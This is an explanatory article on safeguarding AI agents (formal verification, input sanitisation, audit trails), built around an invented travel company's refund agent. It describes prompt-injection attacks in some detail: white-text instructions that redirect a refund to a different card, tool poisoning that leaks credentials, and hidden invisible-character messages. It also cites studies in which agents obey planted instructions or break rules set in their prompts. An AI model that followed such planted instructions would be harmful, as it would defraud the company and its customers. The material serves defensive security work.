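# Formal verification, input sanitisation and audit trails as safeguards for AI agents

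## Agents, their tools and the three safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model selects an action, receives the result and then selects the next action. Coding assistants and web-browsing agents work this way. Their actions are calls to outside software, so an agent can send an email, change a database record or move money, and it may do so just after reading text from a stranger.

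Engineers have borrowed three safeguards for agents from older software security. Input sanitisation removes, escapes or rewrites parts of a text before it reaches the model. Formal verification checks mathematically that every behaviour of a modelled system meets its specification, a precise statement in logic or code of what must or must not happen. An audit trail records what the system did, so that someone can reconstruct it later and dispute it if necessary.

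How much each safeguard can guarantee depends on which part of the agent it covers. The model runs inside a harness, an ordinary program that builds the model's input, carries out its requests and usually writes the log. Engineers can prove facts about the harness, for example that it never releases a refund without a matching booking, and such a proof holds whatever the model outputs. A proof that the model will never request such a refund would have to cover every text that anyone might send it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and made the same distinction. They argue that training lowers the rate at which a model proposes unauthorised actions, but that nobody can formally verify its compliance against arbitrary hostile input. The term "formally verified agent" is therefore unclear unless it comes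 with a statement of which part the proof covers.

### One turn of the loop

The example here is an invented travel company. Its service agent reads customers' emails, looks up and cancels bookings, and sends refund requests to a separate payments agent. Suppose a customer writes that she cannot fly on Friday and wants a refund.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model sees at one step. Here the context contains the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the customer's email. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this assembly for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The items then become a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for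 pieces of text.

The model now produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function with particular arguments. For this customer, the first call would look up booking 4471. The harness, rather than the model, runs the function, appends the result to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model. The context now includes the ticket's price of $340 and the fact that the flight has not left, and the model may propose a cancellation. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the manual for a toolkit for building agents, counts each round trip as one turn, while Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

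Codex sends the full conversation with every request, adding new content to the end and leaving the earlier text unchanged. A sentence that enters the context at the second step is therefore still there at the thirtieth. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, which may or may not keep a planted sentence.

Ordinary code can act between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. With Anthropic's toolkit, a developer can attach hooks, which are functions that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. Blocking a call does not stop the agent. The model receives a rejection message in its context in place of the result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the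 harness as a natural control point for monitoring, verification, logging and enforcement, because the agent's actions pass through it. If a tool can be reached by another route, a check in the harness will miss calls made that way.

### Where other programs and other agents join

The travel company could write its booking tool into the harness. It could also connect to a separate program through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to tools. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that its main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month.

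Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, which is the application that contains the harness, from the servers that offer tools. The host creates one client for each server to carry messages between them. The client first requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and argument schema. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which returns a result that the host places in the context. An MCP tool looks like any other tool to the model, but it may be protected differently. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, but Bolin notes that MCP tools are outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

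By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means that a booking server that receives a request to cancel booking 4471 cannot determine whether the customer wanted the cancellation or a line hidden in an email prompted it.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that servers must validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients should validate results before the model reads them and log tool use for audit. These duties fall on the developers of servers and clients, but an MCP message can be well-formed even if they ignore all of them. A carefully written server also doesn't guarantee a safe agent, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. A Model Context Protocol post on tool labelling (2026) therefore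 treats risk as a property of the session. A tool that reads email is fairly harmless alone, as is a refund tool that only staff can reach, but the travel company has put both in one loop.

The payments agent joins by a different route. A2A, or Agent2Agent, is a standard for handing work from one agent to another; the division of labour in the A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* is MCP for tools and A2A for agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects:

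- an agent card, a public file that lists an agent's skills, its network addresses and the kind of login it expects;
- a task, which stands for one delegated job and carries an identifier and a state;
- a message, which can carry text, files or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

In the example, the service agent reads the payments agent's card and sends it a message requesting a $340 refund on booking 4471, which opens a task. The task may pause in an "input required" state, which would suit a refund waiting for someone's approval, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it completes, the payments agent returns an artifact, perhaps a receipt.

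A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the service agent learns nothing about the payments agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It matters just as much here that the payments agent runs its own loop with its own context. Unless the service agent forwards the customer's email, the payments agent has only the service agent's account of what the customer wants.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

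Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads that makes it act against the intent of its user, or of its operator when the user is the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types malicious text into the system to try to override its instructions, from indirect injection, in which the agent retrieves the text from a web page, a document or a tool's output during an innocent task. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes "tool poisoning", in which the description of a data-fetching tool contains instructions for the model to read a file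 of credentials first and pass on its contents.

Security engineers called the underlying weakness the "confused deputy" problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own home directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

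The user had no authority over the billing file, but the compiler did and used it on the user's behalf. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program like this, which holds legitimate authority and is steered by someone without that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users could then pass on only the rights they already had.

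An agent that reads strangers' email and can move money is in the same position as the compiler. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both MCP and A2A, points out that the same is true of a tool server that uses its own credentials to act for many callers. David C thinks the agent's case is worse. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, he argues, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and avoid using language models where the remaining risk is intolerable.

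That seems right about the model, but the system around it can still limit what a confused model does. Suppose the company's refund tool accepts only a booking number and an amount, and the payment program looks up the original card itself. If every refund goes through that tool, even a thoroughly confused model cannot specify another card. This is close to Hardy's remedy, and it restricts the tool without making the model any harder to fool. Surapani and colleagues also consider capabilities promising, though they found no agent framework that applies them all the way from the human user to the tool.

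### The travel company's rules and the planted refund

The company has four rules.

1. The agent may cancel a booking only if the customer has not flown.
2. Total refunds on a booking may not exceed the price paid.
3. Money returns to the original card.
4. A refund above $200 needs a named person's approval.

The rules require different information. Checking the first requires the state of the booking. Checking the second requires the booking's earlier refunds, because three refunds of $150 on a $400 ticket each look acceptable alone but total $450. Checking the third requires comparing the proposed card with the stored one. The fourth is ambiguous about whether two refunds of $150 on the same booking count as one refund of $300.

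An attacker emails the agent, asking it to cancel an unflown booking that cost $180. Under the signature, in white type on a white background, is a line supposedly from the company's finance desk. It says that the original card has expired and gives the number of another card for the refund. Someone who had bought the ticket with a stolen card could turn the ticket into money this way.

If the company's refund tool does accept a card number, the rest of the attack can succeed. The harness puts the email into the context, including the white text. The model proposes the cancellation, which the rules allow, and then sends the payments agent a request to refund $180 to the new card. The amount is below the approval threshold, so no one reviews the request. The payments agent receives a properly authenticated request from a trusted agent, and the card network receives a valid credential. Only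 the third rule has been broken. Surapani and colleagues trace a very similar path, from an untrusted message in an inbox through a finance sub-agent to a payment, and note that the last service in the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot determine that the message caused the call.

The email is an indirect injection, since the agent works for the company and the text comes from outside. Its sender may be a real customer with the right to ask for a refund, but has no right to choose the card. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a customer's email could make the travel agent do only what the company would let that customer do.

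### Three moments to intervene

Sanitisation filters input before the model reads it. In the example, a filter would strip the white text from the email. Ordinary software can escape a user's text, or send it to a database separately from the command, to ensure that the database treats it as data. This relies on the database keeping data and commands apart, whereas a language model takes in both as one stream. A filter can still remove many attacks, but the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limits outside the model's reasoning that no text in the context can override.

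Verification supplies limits of that kind. Before deployment, engineers can check a model of the harness for any sequence of calls that would break one of the four rules. During a run, a runtime monitor, which is ordinary code, can compare each proposed tool call with the specification and block any that violate it. Here it would block the call because the card in the request differs from the card on file. Verifying that ordinary software meets its specification on every run requires engineers to write down how the program picks its next step, which they cannot do for a language model. They can instead treat the model as a source of arbitrary requests and prove that the harness lets only permitted ones through. This guarantee covers only what the rules cover, so it would not stop the agent from following a planted instruction to cancel an unflown booking against the customer's wishes, which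 breaks none of the four.

Audit trails record actions after they happen. In ordinary software, they were meant to show who did what and on whose authority, assuming that the account named in an entry belonged to whoever made the decision. That assumption can fail with an agent: the entry for the $180 refund names the service agent and its valid credential, but the decision began with a line of white text. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the model read as well as what it did, and some reason to trust that record, since the harness under investigation usually wrote it. David C suggests logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed calls may expose one before it succeeds.

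## Deciding what must be guaranteed and whom to trust

Before the travel company writes a filter or a monitor, it needs to know what text can reach the agent, what each tool can change, which credentials the agent has and who must behave correctly for a rule to hold. Skipping this inventory is risky because a proof about the refund tool gives little protection if the agent can also move money through a tool that nobody listed.

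### An inventory of the agent

Suppose the agent can also answer customers by email. It then has five tools.

| Tool | Who may have written the text it returns | What it changes | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Anyone | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Look up booking | Staff, and customers who filled in the form | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Cancel booking | The booking system | Releases the seat | Only while the seat is unsold |
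| Request refund | The payments agent | Moves money | Rarely |
| Send email | The mail system | Sends text out of the company | No |

Strangers can write parts of the agent's input other than its email. A customer can type anything into the name field of a booking form, and weeks later the agent can receive that text as a result from the company's own database. Strangers may also influence tool descriptions and anything the agent stores between conversations. The Frontier Model Forum warns about stored text in particular, because an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone.

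For each credential, the company should record everything it permits, not just what the agent usually does with it. If a database login can read every booking, anyone who steers the model can too. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two separate graphs, one showing who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other showing where each piece of text came from and where it can flow. An inbox appears in both because the agent has permission to read it and it is a source of hostile instructions. Deciding soundly on a tool call requires both graphs, because a valid credential does not show that the text behind the request should have been allowed to trigger it.

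A tool's description is weak evidence of what the tool changes. MCP has four optional hints for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether it deals with outside parties. When a tool has no hints, clients should assume the riskier answer to each. But according to Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so the company has to read the tool's code or run it in a test environment.

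The inventory ends with the trusted base, the parts of the system that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The trusted base differs from rule to rule. For the rule that refunds go to the original card, it includes the code that compares the cards, the database record of the original card, everyone who can edit that code or record, and the payments agent if it could still substitute another card. It should not include the customer or the model, because nobody can prove how either will behave.

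### From losses to requirements

An inventory shows what could happen but not which outcomes matter. Analysts can work that out with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation and other fields. It looks for harm caused by interactions between parts, even when each part works as designed. Analysts draw the system as controllers that issue actions and receive feedback, then ask how each action could be unsafe. The method's handbook lists four ways: the controller fails to issue the action, issues it when it does harm, issues it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

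Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to agents. They identify the people the agent affects, directly or indirectly, and ask what each of them values. The opposite of each value is a potential loss. They then look for agent behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses are serious enough to address, and write requirements to prevent those. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with its user's clinic appointment and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though nobody attacked the agent and every tool worked correctly.

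For the travel company, the same steps might give the following.

| Loss | Hazardous state | Unsafe action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company or a cardholder loses money | A refund is on its way to a card that did not pay | Requesting a refund to a card named in an email | Refunds go only to the card that paid |
| A customer loses a flight she wanted | Her seat is on sale again | Cancelling because of text that someone else wrote | Only the booking's holder can trigger a cancellation |
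| A customer is out of pocket | She has neither a ticket nor a refund under way | Cancelling and never requesting the refund | Every refundable cancellation leads to a refund |

A hazard here is a state that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, as defined in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). Inverting a hazard gives a requirement that the system never enter that state. Of the three requirements, only the one about cards was among the company's four original rules. The other two are new, and the one about cancellations covers the planted instruction that the original rules would have let through.

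The analysis should also cover the safeguards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool and found hazards such as a model call that isn't logged and a rule file that changes between runs. The travel company's monitor could fail in the same ways.

A requirement written in prose can be interpreted in different ways, so Doshi and colleagues translate each one into a specification that a program can check, although the translation can introduce errors. The card requirement would become a specification that every refund call must use the card on file for that booking. They then sort specifications into four tiers. In the example, the company would block any refund to another card, require a refund after each refundable cancellation, allow small refunds to the original card without confirmation, and have a person confirm those above $200.

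### Labels for tools, and how far anyone has tested them

A program can apply such specifications only if it knows which data is private and which tools send data out. Doshi and colleagues would therefore replace MCP's optional hints with compulsory labels for at least three things: what a tool can do (read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The email reader's output would be labelled "untrusted", a booking record "private", and the sending tool "external write". Labels can also record doubt, so a field marked "unsure" for personal information could trigger a question to the user.

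Someone has to label the tools correctly. A company can label its own, but for tools from an open market Doshi and colleagues rely on trusted vendors or certification. Having a language model assign labels from tool descriptions is cheaper but less reliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tried this on 120 tools, many of them deliberately hard cases but none with an intentionally misleading description. When a simulated rule forbade a whole category of action, such as deleting, 14% of the tools it should have blocked got through.

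There is little evidence so far for the full proposal. Doshi and colleagues modelled the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every case up to a chosen size. The analyser quickly found a run that leaked private data when the policies were absent, and found none when they were applied. The policies still allowed useful runs, such as rescheduling an event and notifying people. This supports the logic of the policies for runs up to that size, assuming every label is right. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept a live agent's calls.

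A later study by an overlapping group, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), tested some of the remaining steps. The researchers ran an automated STPA tool on an assistant for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements. That was far more than they could examine, so they sampled 205 and condensed them to 38. Automation evidently makes requirements easy to produce, but people still have to choose which ones matter.

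Hong and colleagues then combined these with requirements from other sources, including airline and in-car assistants, and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the resulting 126. All but five of the 93 needed only simple checks. One benchmark's airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already flown, because the rule against it, which is also the travel company's first rule, appeared only in the model's instructions. When enforceable rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke at least one in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and setting. Code that rejected calls that broke these rules made the violations impossible, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

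### Finding dangerous sets of tools

Reviewing tools one at a time misses harm that arises only when several are combined. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, the model fetches the private data, and another tool sends it to the attacker. Almost any outgoing connection meets Willison's third condition, including loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

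To use this as a test, the company records which of the three each tool provides, then checks whether the tools in one session together provide all three. Reading email exposes the agent to untrusted content, looking up bookings gives it private data, and sending email lets data out, so this set fails. A stranger could email the agent to ask for another passenger's itinerary and receive it in the reply.

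Removing any one capability blocks this kind of theft. The Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting email only from trusted senders, narrowing what the agent can read, or sending only to approved recipients. A travel company can't refuse email from strangers, and limiting replies to the sender doesn't help when the sender is the attacker. But it can limit which private data the agent reads. If the harness restricts lookups to the logged-in customer's bookings, an instruction planted in her email can extract only what she could already see.

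In practice, combinations of tools matter more than single tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools from 1,360 servers. A first analysis flagged 5,666 as potentially risky, and test runs confirmed 1,062. Of these, 487 bring in outside content, 406 reach private data and 190 can send data out, but only two do all three. Choosing one tool for each function gives some 37 million combinations. No user installs all the tools, but a review that approves them one at a time would pass nearly every dangerous combination. Zhao and colleagues built ten such combinations and stole data with nine.

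For large collections of tools, *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes an automated search for chains in which one tool's output could feed or enable another. The search builds a graph with an arrow for each such link, then lists the chains. A language model proposes the arrows, and fixed checks discard any that the tools' source code doesn't support.

Willison's test is about data theft, but the planted refund involves no stolen data. It needs only untrusted text and a tool that moves money. The company should therefore run a second search for sessions that combine untrusted text with any effect it cannot reliably undo. Those effects are cancellations, refunds and outgoing email, according to the inventory above.

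### Four kinds of property

The requirements differ in how much a checker must know to apply them, and this largely determines which safeguard fits.

| Kind of property | Example | What a checker must know | Safeguard that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single call | The refund goes to the card that paid | The call and the booking record | A runtime monitor |
| A sequence of calls | Refunds on a booking never exceed its price | Every earlier refund on it | A monitor with a running total |
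| Data flow | No other customer's details reach an outgoing email | Where the text came from | Labels that follow the data |
| Something that must eventually happen | Every refundable cancellation leads to a refund | What is still outstanding | Harness code that performs the step, and a log |

In the airline benchmark that Hong and colleagues studied, checks on a single call's arguments, such as whether the ticket belongs to the user, covered 81% of the enforceable requirements.

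Enforcing a rule about a sequence of actions requires a record of earlier actions. If two copies of the agent handle two emails about one booking at the same time, each may read a refund total of zero and pay in full. The running total should therefore be kept in the payment system, which can process one refund at a time. Engineers can look for such mistakes before deployment with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a modelled system, looking for violations.

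Even a complete list of calls may not be enough to control data flow. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The paper's monitor, which records which files derive from which, caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any record of earlier steps. Information-flow control develops this idea by labelling data by origin and secrecy and using the labels to decide where it may go.

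A monitor that only blocks calls can't make a refund happen, because the model may cancel the booking and then stop. It is safer for the harness to start the refund itself once the cancellation succeeds. A model checker can show that the harness keeps trying until the refund goes through, provided that the payments agent eventually answers, which puts that agent in the trusted base. The guarantee also needs a deadline, such as three days, because a log can show that a refund is late but not that it will never come.

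The table has no row for input sanitisation because removing planted text makes all four kinds of violation less likely but does not rule out any of them.

### Wishes that resist specification

The company also wants its agent to act as the customer would want. No program can check a goal that vague, and many published tests of agents are no more precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% stated no requirements, while another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", with no definition of the word.

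Even in more careful policies, they found four kinds of requirement that code could not easily enforce: the right tone, no invented information, a set order of conversation, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, so somebody must judge what counts as asking. A designer can substitute a narrower rule, such as Hong and colleagues' example, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who wrote "I want something for my trouble".

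The travel company faces the same trade-off with cancellations. It could replace the requirement "cancel only if the customer wants it" with "cancel only after the booking's holder clicks a link sent to the address on file". This would stop a cancellation planted by a stranger who cannot open that mailbox, but it would add a step for every honest customer.

### What human approval adds, and how repetition weakens it

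When no rule captures what someone wants, a person can sometimes judge instead. The customer knows whether she wants to fly, and a refund clerk may recognise an implausible story. Developers often require this judgement only for certain actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguard in OpenAI's Operator agent: confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refusal of high-risk operations.

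How well people judge an agent's requests depends partly on what they see. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw an ordinary short prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who saw the exact details of the call approved 43%, and those who also saw the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps approved 33%. A fourth group saw the same facts as in the log, but with the consequence spelled out, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. They approved 24%. With only 20 people per group, the drop from 33% to 24% could be chance. The better-informed volunteers also took about twice as long as those with the short prompt, and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

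Half the requests in that experiment were attacks, so the volunteers had reason to stay alert. In ordinary use nearly every request is harmless, and attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user, which may have lowered the refusal rates but does not explain the decline. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, which is far more than the testers refused but still not a guarantee.

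*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review agent-written code approve more of it over time and comment 28% less. Some of this change may reflect earned trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105 cases, the user had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

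In a study by Yan, people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than people who approved every action individually. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who approved actions individually blocked about 60% of the seven, and those who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less. The rule writers had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed and may well have welcomed.

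This suggests that the travel company should show approvers few prompts, with more information in each. The person who approves a refund above $200 should see the price paid, earlier refunds on the booking and the email that led to the request. The threshold should apply to the total refunded on the booking, so that nobody can avoid review by splitting a refund in two. The monitor should still compare the cards, because an attacker could tire the approver with forty ordinary refund requests before sending a fraudulent one, but the monitor would check every card the same way.

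## Cleaning the text an agent reads

The travel company's monitor can block a refund to the wrong card, but by then the model has treated the planted line as an instruction and may act on it in a way that no rule covers. Sanitisation tries to remove the line before the model reads it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives a sanitiser two aims, to neutralise planted instructions and to keep as much useful text as possible. These aims conflict, because deleting a whole email removes any planted instruction but also removes the useful text. A test of a sanitiser therefore needs to measure at least the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes.

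The harness should apply the filter whenever it adds a tool result to the context, and for every tool whose output a stranger can influence, including booking lookups.

### Types, characters and patterns

The strictest check compares data with a schema, which lists the permitted fields and the type and range of each. For example, a booking number must be an integer and a departure date must be a date. Fields limited to these types cannot hold a sentence, so they cannot hold an instruction.

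*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the check to free text, such as emails, by using two models. A quarantined model, which has no control over the agent's actions, reads the untrusted text and fills in a form. The acting model sees only the form, whose fields can hold whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer wrote. In a shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model reduces each product review to two integers that rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Lists in the form must be short, because a long list of numbers could encode a sentence. The researchers built shopping, calendar and bug-fixing agents this way, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all three.

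The travel company's form might contain a booking number and a choice between "cancel", "change" and "question", so it would have no field for the planted line about a new card. But if a developer added a field for a card number, the attacker's number would fit, because it is just digits. Type checks keep out instructions but not false values, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the threat they address.

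The method needs an extra model call and loses whatever the form has no field for, such as a customer's explanation that she is cancelling because of a death in the family. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar scheme that allows an exception. If typed answers cannot solve a task, the second model may return free text, but only after the user has seen the question, the source text and the proposed answer, and has approved the answer. The result then depends on how carefully users review what they approve.

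When the agent does need the text itself, cleaning can start with its characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains many variants of the same letter and many invisible characters. Normalisation converts variants, such as the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, to one standard form. Most invisible characters survive normalisation, so a separate step has to remove them. Both steps should come before any search for suspicious phrases. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) shows that zero-width characters placed between the words of a database command change its tokens enough that a simple signature no longer matches.

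Invisible characters can also carry a complete message. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used them to hide short instructions in trivia questions and graded 8,308 answers from five models. Without hints or tools, the models followed the hidden instruction in at most 1.1% of cases. When the system prompt explained the encoding and the model could run code to decode it, the rate reached 100% for the most susceptible combinations. The low figure is closer to the travel company's situation, because a stranger who can only send email does not write the system prompt.

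It is easy to remove characters but hard to decide which ones. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found that 130 were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Graves warns against deleting every zero-width character, because several Indic scripts and many emoji need them, and recommends targeting ranges and sequences that can encode messages.

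None of this would affect the white text in the travel company's email, because it consists of ordinary letters coloured by the email's formatting. To catch it, the harness must compare the text's colour with its background before converting the email to plain text, because the conversion discards the colour that distinguishes the planted sentence from the rest.

Pattern filters search for known phrases or formats and need no model call. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studies agents that analyse compiled programs, where planted text may imitate the special markers that separate parts of a model's input. These imitations have a regular shape, so a short search expression can find them. *SPILLWAY* (2026) combines such rules with a separate check on what each call would do. One of its rules looks for claims that a payee's account has changed, and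 a similar rule might catch the planted refund. But these filters match wording, and David C advises wariness of any list of forbidden phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". They also remove harmless text. If a customer forwards a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine, a filter could remove the passage she is asking about.

### Classifiers that reject a whole input

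A trained classifier evaluates a text's meaning, so it depends less on exact wording. In the simplest setup, it scores each tool result, and the harness blocks any that score above a set threshold.

Researchers often test this and other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack messaging system. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 97 user tasks, such as managing an inbox, and 629 security cases. In each security case, a tool returns text containing a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the attacker's specific goal is achieved in the simulated environment. The benchmark also counts how many user tasks the agent completes. The following results are for an agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

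| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Security cases in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 34.7% |
| Classifier that blocks the whole input | 7% | 0% |
| Word-by-word filter trained to spot attacks | 79% | 21.9% |
| CommandSans, first version | 74% | 5.8% |
| CommandSans, second version | 77% | 3.5% |

The blocking classifier stopped every attack, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 7% of its tasks even when nobody was attacking.

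Long texts are harder still, because a planted sentence makes up only a tiny part of them. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on six sets of documents from a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Two of the detectors flagged every clean document. The third, Meta's PromptGuard, flagged none of them but missed 50% to 99% of the documents with planted text, depending on the set.

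Even a much better classifier would have trouble with a real inbox, where attacks are rare. Suppose the travel company receives 10,000 emails a day, ten of them hostile, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest emails. It would block about 100 honest emails a day to stop at most ten attacks.

### Removing only the suspicious words

A filter that deletes only part of a text does less harm when it makes a mistake. The sentence-based method above removes whole sentences, while CommandSans removes individual tokens.

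CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, starts from the security principle that data should not contain executable instructions. It labels every token that belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, whether hostile or harmless, and the harness deletes those tokens. Instructions addressed to people, such as a request to send a form by Friday, should stay.

To train the filter, the researchers had GPT-4 mark such instructions in 4,000 ordinary examples of chat and tool use, none of them attacks. They then trained a model with 279 million parameters to reproduce the marks. For the second version, they added about 5,000 synthetic tool outputs with planted instructions, and inserted random characters and formatting tags as noise. They kept the model small so that it could recognise instructions but not follow them. When they used GPT-4 itself as the filter, it obeyed a planted instruction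 to skip everything between certain tags and returned the hostile email unchanged.

The word-by-word filter trained on attacks had a similar design to CommandSans but still let through 21.9% of attacks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from looking for instructions in general. The effect of CommandSans on ordinary work is less clear. The agent completed more tasks with CommandSans when it ran on GPT-4o, but fewer when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences could be chance, since the largest is eleven tasks out of 97 and the others are eight or fewer.

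Results on another benchmark, BIPIA, varied more. When the agent answered questions about emails, the first version of CommandSans cut successful attacks from 68.5% of cases to 5.5%, but the second version, which did better on AgentDojo, only cut them to 18.5%. Neither version helped much with questions about code, because the filter removed the planted instruction but left the accompanying malicious code. Expert attackers who could see what the filter deleted also found a few ways past it, including one that presented the instruction as a compliance rule.

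The travel company has a further problem with this principle, because its customers' emails are requests. If a customer knows that an AI agent reads the mailbox and writes "please cancel my Friday flight", a filter that deletes instructions to AI systems might delete the request. The company would have to test the filter on its own emails, and might have to train it to keep the kinds of request customers are entitled to make.

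PISanitizer finds planted instructions by deliberately prompting a model to follow them. It relies on attention, which is how a language model weighs each earlier token when it produces the next one. The procedure has five steps.

1. A helper model, an open model with 8 billion parameters, receives the text along with an order to do anything the text tells it to do.
2. The helper produces a single token of output and stops.
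3. The program gives every token in the text a score. Within each layer of the helper it averages the attention that the output paid to that token, and it then takes the highest of these averages across layers. In symbols, the score of token *k* is max over layers *l* of (1/*H*) Σ *a*(*k*, *l*, *h*), where *a* is the attention weight and the sum runs over the layer's *H* attention heads.
4. It smooths the scores, merges neighbouring peaks into groups and deletes the group with the highest score, provided that score exceeds a threshold.
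5. It repeats the process until there is nothing left to delete, up to five times.

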